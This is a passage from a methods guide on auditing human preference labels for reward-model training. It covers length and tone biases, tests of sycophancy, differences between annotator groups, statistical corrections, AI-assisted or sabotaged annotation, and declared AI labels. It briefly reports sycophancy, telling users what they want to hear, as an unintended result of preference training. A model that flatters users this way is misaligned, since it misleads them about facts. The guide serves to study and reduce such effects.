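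The regression can only separate the effects of features that the team has measured. If longer responses are also more complete and the model has no term for completeness, the length coefficient will include the effect of completeness. The correctness labels shouldn't come from the annotators under audit, since whatever biases their choices may also affect which errors they notice.

### Matched pairs that change one feature

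A team can test whether a feature changes annotators' choices by editing a response so that only that feature differs. An editor might add sentences that repeat what the response already says, or turn a paragraph into a list with the same words. If annotators choose the padded version in 240 of 400 pairs, or 60%, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%. Both versions make the same claims, so correctness can't explain the preference.

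Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of confident tone in a similar way. They generated responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted annotators' judgments of errors, so a regression that uses such judgments to control for correctness would understate the effect of tone. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on preference scores makes models disproportionately assertive. Generated versions match each other less closely in content than edited ones, because a model that writes more confidently may also change what it says.

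Observational data suggests that the taste for confidence depends on the setting. After controlling for length, Movva and colleagues estimated how much a feature changes a response's chance of winning:

- In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 percentage points.
- In a dataset of Reddit comments, a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points.
- In PRISM, asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points.

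PRISM encouraged people to discuss contested topics such as abortion and religion, where a definitive answer is often less appropriate.

Testing for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, requires changing the prompt instead. Suppose one group of annotators sees "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" and another sees "I'm sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Is it?" Both groups compare the same two responses, one saying yes and one correcting the error. If 10% of judgments favour the false answer after the neutral question and 25% after the confident one, the user's stated belief accounts for the 15-point increase. With 200 judgments in each group, spread over many such questions, the margin of error on that increase is about 7 points.

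Movva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy as an unintended result of preference training, but their own data gives only indirect evidence of it. In Community Alignment, optimistic framing without criticism raised a response's chance of winning by 12 points, while Reddit users preferred a critical stance. Optimism isn't the same as agreeing with the user, so a team worried about sycophancy should still run the test with stated beliefs.

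### Differences between groups of annotators

Explaining why groups of annotators in PRISM differ is difficult. The PRISM team reported that people born in one region ranked Mistral-7b unusually high, while people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) used a language model to look for explanations. Its output suggested that people from the first region liked concise answers and people from the second wanted more detail.

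This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the samples contained only 30 and 80 pairs, and the researchers tested the explanations on the pairs that had produced them. They also selected pairs in which Mistral-7b had won or Llama-2-7b had lost, so the explanations may describe the models' styles more than the groups' tastes. Each PRISM prompt also has only one annotator, so the groups may have differed in what they asked.

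Community Alignment was designed to allow better comparisons, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. Before collecting it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four responses. Three responses varied along a dimension of values, such as traditional versus secular, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

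People within each country differed widely on the value dimensions, but the countries had similar distributions. A team that hired one annotator per country and treated each as representative of their country would mostly measure individual taste. The countries did differ in how often people chose the default answer, which was 61% of the time in the United States but 35% in India, and the main analysis left those choices out. This difference may not reflect values, since most participants outside the United States read translations.

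An audit can also miss a difference between annotators if the responses give them no chance to express it. If both responses in every pair are secular, for example, religious and secular annotators can't show that they disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that in 60–80% of cases, a set of four model responses included no traditional response, or none that emphasised security and survival. When they asked one model to write four responses that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%.

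Movva and colleagues compared groups of annotators in Community Alignment and found 17 differences that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For example, annotators' politics affected how they judged cultural or spiritual reflections, and country affected how they judged unstructured prose. The published p-values show neither the size nor the direction of these differences. The p-values may also be too small, because the test doesn't seem to account for repeated judgments by the same person.

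Group membership is a poor guide to which annotators are reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were. A difference between groups is a reason to check the guidelines if the project is prescriptive, while in a descriptive project the bias to look for is a sample that doesn't match the population.

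### Two vendors and one scale

The HelpSteer3-Preference scores from Scale AI have peaks near −2 and 2, while those from Translated have a single peak near 0. The vendors' training could be the cause, but Wang and colleagues also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the responses more alike. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the general and science prompts came from WildChat, a newer one.

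The code subset and the older dataset help to test these explanations:

| Data | Vendor | Prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Two peaks |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Two peaks |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | One peak |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One peak |

Neither the vendor nor the prompt source alone explains the shape of the distribution. HelpSteer2-Preference would have two peaks if the vendor determined the shape, and the code subset would have one if the prompt source did. Scale AI may have changed its training between the projects, and code may produce strong preferences because a program often either works or doesn't. The peak at 0 is not direct evidence of hedging, because these scores are averages of conflicting choices.

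The difference matters if training uses preference strength. With the scaled loss, a vendor's habit of choosing "better" rather than "slightly better" could double the influence of its pairs. Ranking strengths within each vendor, or each annotator, would remove this effect, but also any real difference in how clear-cut the comparisons were. It is therefore safer to have both vendors judge a shared set first.

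### Audits that discover features from the data

All of these tests require the team to suspect a feature in advance. Several methods search for features instead.

For *Value Imprint*, Obi and colleagues derived categories of human values from philosophy and ethics journals, labeled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier chose the right category in 84% of the 500 results checked. In the hand-labeled data, 37% of items expressed information seeking and 31% wisdom or knowledge, but only 3% justice or human and animal rights.

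The researchers combined the chosen and rejected texts, so these figures describe what the dataset is about, not what annotators favoured. If justice appears in 3% of both the chosen and the rejected texts, annotators had no lean towards or against it. A team could look for a lean by comparing the categories of the chosen and rejected responses within each pair.

Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, looks for principles that predict the labels:

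1. A language model sees pairs with their labels and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to every pair and says which response it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to predict the labels, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

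To look for biases, the researchers tested 400 principles on 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often each principle matched the human choice, with the share of pairs it applied to in brackets. A match rate of 50% means the human choices showed no preference for or against the principle.

| Select the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
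|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| uses a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality before information | Too few cases | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

Findeis and colleagues describe the preference for long responses as consistent across the datasets, but in AlpacaEval the principle applied to only about 520 pairs, so the 52.2% result is well within the margin of error. The preference for numbered lists is stronger but affects fewer pairs.

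*What's In My Human Feedback?* identifies how responses differ before using the preference labels. It converts the two responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using about 4 of 32 learned features. A language model names each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong, and another model checks the name on 300 other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects which response annotators choose, controlling for length.

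In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, and the strongest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests. Inverse Constitutional AI did not detect either preference. Across five datasets, 43 of the 50 strongest features found by Movva and colleagues significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. That method tends to find broader principles, so the two can complement each other.

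A discovered feature still needs interpretation. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators disliked sustainability advice where it was irrelevant. When a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of sustainability. The instruction to write responses with diverse values may have produced many such digressions. The annotators probably weren't hostile to the environment, since 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

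Neither method shows what caused people's choices. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their method is therefore best for finding tendencies that a team can test with matched pairs.

### False alarms among 500 annotators

If an audit includes many tests for bias, some unbiased annotators will fail by chance. If a team tests 500 unbiased annotators for position bias at the 5% level, about 25 will fail. With 200 judgments each, an annotator fails by choosing the same position in more than about 57% of comparisons.

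The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each annotator is tested at the 0.01% level. The chance of any false alarm is then about 5%, but the test flags only people who choose one position at least 64% of the time. It would catch an annotator with a true rate of 60% only about 14% of the time, compared with 81% without the correction. Movva and colleagues used Bonferroni for their features, where it misses fewer real effects because they had 22 features and many thousands of judgments in Chatbot Arena.

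For annotators, it usually makes more sense to limit the share of false alarms among those flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition:

p-value in place k ≤ (k / number of tests) × accepted share of false alarms

With 500 tests and an accepted share of false flags of 10%, the limit for the 40th smallest p-value is 0.008. If that p-value is 0.007 and no larger one meets its own limit, the team flags 40 people and should expect at most about four of them to be unbiased.

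Another option is to test everyone at the 5% level and repeat the test on new comparisons for those who fail. Only about one of the 25 unbiased people who fail the first test would fail the second. An annotator with a true rate of 60% would fail both tests about 66% of the time.

In large samples, even trivial leans can be statistically significant. With 7,118 pairs, a split of 51.2% to 48.8% would be significant at the 5% level. Teams should decide before the audit how large a lean must be to justify action.

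### What to do after a finding

If a few annotators have a lean that the others don't, the team should retrain them and measure them again on new comparisons. Some will improve even without training, because people who were flagged partly through bad luck tend to get more ordinary results next time. Training a random half first and comparing the two halves would show how much of the improvement comes from the training.

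If nearly all annotators share the same bias, the team should reword the guidelines. To correct a bias toward longer responses, the guidelines could say that extra length counts only if it adds something the user needs, and give an example of a long response that loses. Annotators may then overcorrect and penalize length, so the team should repeat the matched pairs after the change.

**Reweighting** can help if the sample is unbalanced. Suppose 80% of the judgments come from a country where 70% of people prefer lists, and 20% from one where 40% do. The raw data shows a 64% preference for lists. If the product has equally many users in both countries, giving each country the same total weight lowers this to 55%. Reweighting works less well for length. A team could give less weight to pairs in which the longer response won, until long and short responses win equally often. But if the longer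 response really was better in some of these pairs, the new weights would teach the model to undervalue longer responses.

**Relabeling** makes sense when the choices break a clear policy. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which visitors had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities did not measurably change. The new labels reflect the developers' policy rather than the visitors' preferences, so the original choices should stay in the judgments table.

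A team can **accept** the lean if it is small and training can't amplify it. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, without their order, so position bias affects it only through wrong labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 won only about 230 more pairs than it would have in an even split, and annotators may not have caused all of that lean. A model that reads both responses together can learn to favour a position. Wang and colleagues trained one such model with an added copy of each pair in which the responses and the label were reversed. Its RewardBench score was 88.1 with these copies and 86.8 without them. A lean of the same size towards long responses would be harder to accept, because a reward model can detect length and a language model trained on its scores can easily write longer responses.

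## AI-generated labels and careless or dishonest answers

An audit for bias assumes that annotators gave the answers recorded under their names. If someone pastes both responses into a chatbot and submits its choice, the label records the chatbot's judgment instead. It therefore helps to ask whose judgment each label contains:

| Kind of label | What happens | Whose judgment | What to do with it |
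|---|---|---|---|
| Declared AI label | The team has a language model judge the comparison | The model's | Keep it, marked as AI |
| Permitted AI help | An annotator checks a fact with an approved tool, then decides | The annotator's, influenced by the tool | Keep it, with a record of the help |
| Undeclared AI use | An annotator submits a chatbot's choice as their own | The chatbot's | Remove it from the human labels |
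| Random answer | An annotator clicks without reading | Nobody's | Remove it |
| Sabotage | An annotator picks the worse response on purpose | The annotator's, reversed | Remove it |

Suppose honest annotators are right 84% of the time. If 10% of the judgments become random, overall accuracy falls to 80.6%. If that 10% instead comes from saboteurs, who identify the better response as often as honest annotators but deliberately choose the other one, accuracy falls to 77.2%, which is twice as large a drop. Undeclared AI use may not lower accuracy. But if all three annotators of a comparison ask the same chatbot and vote unanimously, agreement looks excellent even though the votes reflect only one judgment.

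### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

For 404 Media's September 2026 investigation, Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work.

One set of instructions for people who review contractors' work forbids AI detectors because they are unreliable. It tells reviewers to look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

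Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. OpenAI declined to comment.

A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, said they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. They weren't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating results too. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they are evidence that such behaviour happens but not of how common it is.

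### Measured rates of AI use

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of AI use. It linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their work on the recruitment site Prolific. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text, in a survey about drones on both Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It also cites an early estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues.

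| Period | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (published) | Veselovsky and colleagues | Text classifier and keystrokes, summarising task | 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers |
| July–August 2025 | Xu and Malkin | Pasted text and other signs | Under 10% of people on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
| December 2022–February 2026 | Sehgal and colleagues | Chat histories | 1% of submissions, 68% of workers at least once |
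| July 2026 | Sehgal and colleagues | Survey of 2,500 Prolific workers | 11% admitted ever using AI, or 14% when asked indirectly |

Many people can have used AI at least once even when it affects few answers. The 1% figure leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. It also covers research studies rather than professional preference annotation, where long written critiques may make a chatbot more tempting. Xu and Malkin had no confirmed cases to check their signs against, and their groups had only about 50 people each.

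Of the 408 workers, 21 made 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. Judging by the published totals, these 21 seem to have used ChatGPT in about one in 18 of their submissions, so checking a few answers could easily miss it.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

Researchers often take very fast work as a sign of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of 100 with experience, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and 28 of those 44 named unusual speed as a sign. But Sehgal and colleagues found that assisted submissions tended to take longer, perhaps because longer studies give people more reasons to ask for help. A four-second answer is therefore better evidence of carelessness than of AI use.

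Repeated phrasing is more suspicious when several annotators use the same unusual sentence. Repetition means little if the guidelines prescribe an opening sentence, as they did for HelpSteer3-Preference. Polished or formal writing is also weak evidence, since some people write that way.

Gold items catch careless annotators, but chatbots usually answer them correctly. Someone guessing on 20 two-way items gets five or fewer right only 2% of the time, so a score of three suggests that the person is choosing wrong answers on purpose or has misread the scale.

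A rationale that describes something in neither response suggests that the annotator didn't read them. Describing the wrong response may be an honest mistake, because people in Wu's experiment sometimes justified choices they had not made. A rationale that fits well proves little, since a chatbot can easily write one.

Xu and Malkin regarded copying and pasting as a relatively reliable sign. But preference annotators often have to look up facts, so copying a phrase into a search engine is part of the job. Blocking copy and paste isn't an easy solution either, because it lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk.

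Clues in written text can all miss AI help with choices, ratings and exact answers. About half of the assisted submissions in the chat histories involved answers of these kinds. For example, an annotator can ask a chatbot which response is better, click on that one and write the reason unaided.

### Base rates and false accusations

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-assisted answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. This is what happens with 10,000 answers:

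| Answers with AI help | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 80% | 7,200 | 100 | 99% |

Each row uses the same detector. When AI use is rare, most flags are false because honest answers far outnumber AI-generated ones. An honest annotator who submits 20 answers has a 64% chance of at least one flag, so a rule that dismisses people after their first flag would remove most honest annotators who submit that many.

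A second flag on the same answer, from another equally accurate detector, would raise the chance of AI use from 15% to 77% at the 1% rate if the two detectors make independent mistakes. But if both react to formal writing, they will flag the same honest people twice. Reviewers should therefore judge the overall pattern across different kinds of evidence, such as paste records, gold items and rationales.

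### Review and appeal

Dismissing an annotator should require more evidence than excluding a label, because a wrongly dismissed annotator loses their income, not just one judgment from the dataset. Among the 44 researchers who noticed AI-generated answers, 25 excluded them and 12 kept them with a flag, but 17 also blocked the workers. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that penalising people on unreliable signals raises ethical concerns. Researchers can also fail to penalise clear violations. In the Prolific data, workers were paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision existed.

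According to the document Cox obtained, reviewers should not explain their suspicions to contractors, because contractors could then hide their AI use better. The concern is understandable, but nobody can answer an accusation without knowing what it is about. A fair compromise is to tell the annotator which answers are in question without listing every clue. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict can then hear the annotator's explanation and watch them judge a few new comparisons.

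The team should keep the disputed labels out of training until the review is over, but still pay for the work in the meantime. It should also count how many appeals succeed. If half of them do, the reviewers are accusing people too readily.

### Estimating how carefully ordinary users choose

Cai and Li estimate how attentive chatbot users are from how often they prefer the stronger of two models. In a test with 400 simulated users, they dropped the 20% who seemed least attentive and used DPO to train a model on the others' preferences. Its win rate against the starting model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than without the filter, depending on the dataset and the mix of users. When both answers came from the same model, the filter made no difference.

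A reward model made the attentive users' choices in this test, so the results don't show how well the method works on real people. The method also can't represent sabotage, because attentiveness runs from 0 (guessing) to 1. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, then over 50 comparisons an attentive user would choose it about 37 times, a guesser 25 times and a saboteur 13 times. The method would treat the saboteur as a guesser and probably remove both. But a guesser would choose the stronger model 13 times or fewer in less than 1 in 1,000 cases, so a team should look at such low scores separately.

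### Declared AI labels

AI labels are cheap, and they can match people's choices well. For *TaP*, three PhD students and six language models judged the same 300 pairs of Chinese responses:

| Compared judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% |
| Two models | 90–96% |

The paper concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. Their agreement with people gives this some support, but the people were three students from one field, which is a narrow sample. One student agreed with the models 83–90% of the time and another only 74–80%. The 65 models that wrote the responses also varied widely in size, so many comparisons may have been easy. The preference labels in the final dataset came from GPT-4 alone.

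As with people, high agreement between models can't reveal the mistakes they share. Six copies of one model with no randomness would agree 100% of the time, and the last five would add no information. Different models learn from similar text and can share a bias, such as one toward long answers. To find such mistakes, a team has to compare the labels with something outside the models, such as verified facts or the judgments of the people the labels should represent.

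In *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), coding agents rebuilt scientific figures as editable slides, GPT-5.4 scored each slide, and annotators compared pairs of slides. When an annotator preferred one slide, GPT-5.4 gave it the higher score 72% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other only 59% of the time on the 154 pairs that several people judged.

This doesn't show that the AI judge is better than a person. If people's mistakes are independent, 59% agreement between people implies that a perfect judge would match each person about 71% of the time. The judge's 72% agreement with them would make GPT-5.4 practically perfect, which is hard to believe. The 59% comes from only 154 pairs, so it has a margin of error of about 8 points. The 72% also excludes ties, and the paper doesn't say whether the 59% does. With ties included, the judge matched people only 51–53% of the time.

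An AI judge's instructions also affect how useful its labels are for training. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the same model label responses with six different prompts, then trained a model on each set of labels with DPO. The trained model's average benchmark score was 43.5 when the judge scored one response at a time with a simple prompt, and 40.3 when it compared two responses with detailed guidelines and explanations. Detailed guidelines can make people more consistent, but the same text may not improve an AI judge.

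### Dividing the work between people and AI

A team can use both human and AI annotators for the same dataset. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) start with comparisons that have both human and AI labels. They train a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of the two, and use its predictions to decide which comparisons to send to people. The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity.

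One drawback is that the team first needs a set of comparisons with both kinds of label. The prediction also depends on the benchmark, so the method may send people only the comparisons that improve the score on it.

A simpler rule is to have people judge the comparisons on which the AI judge's two scores are close. In ReFigBench, the AI judge matched people's preferences 47% of the time when its scores differed by less than 2 points out of 100, 58% at 2–5 points, 70% at 5–10 points and 87% at 10 points or more. The last group made up 42% of the comparisons on which people had a preference. A team could use the AI judge's labels for that group and pay people to judge the rest.

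People should still judge a random sample of the comparisons that the AI judge labels with confidence. Otherwise, nobody will notice an error that it makes confidently every time.

### Recording the source of each label

The judgments table needs two fields, one for the declared source and one for the result of any review. An annotator who secretly uses a chatbot will still be recorded as a human source, and a reviewer's suspicion doesn't prove that the annotator used one.

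- **Declared source:** a person, a person with AI help, or a model.
- **Review status:** not reviewed, under review, cleared or confirmed, with the date and the evidence.

For an AI label, the team should also store the exact model version, the full prompt, the order of the responses and the raw output. If annotators are allowed to use a tool for help, the team should store what the tool showed them. If the tool suggests a choice, the annotator should answer before seeing the suggestion, and the team should keep the answers from before and after it.

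Suppose three annotators compare two responses, and response 1 wins by two votes to one. A review later confirms that one of the votes for response 1 came from a chatbot. The two remaining votes are tied, so the comparison needs another human judgment. The team can find the affected training pair and rebuild it only if it kept the three answers and their sources.
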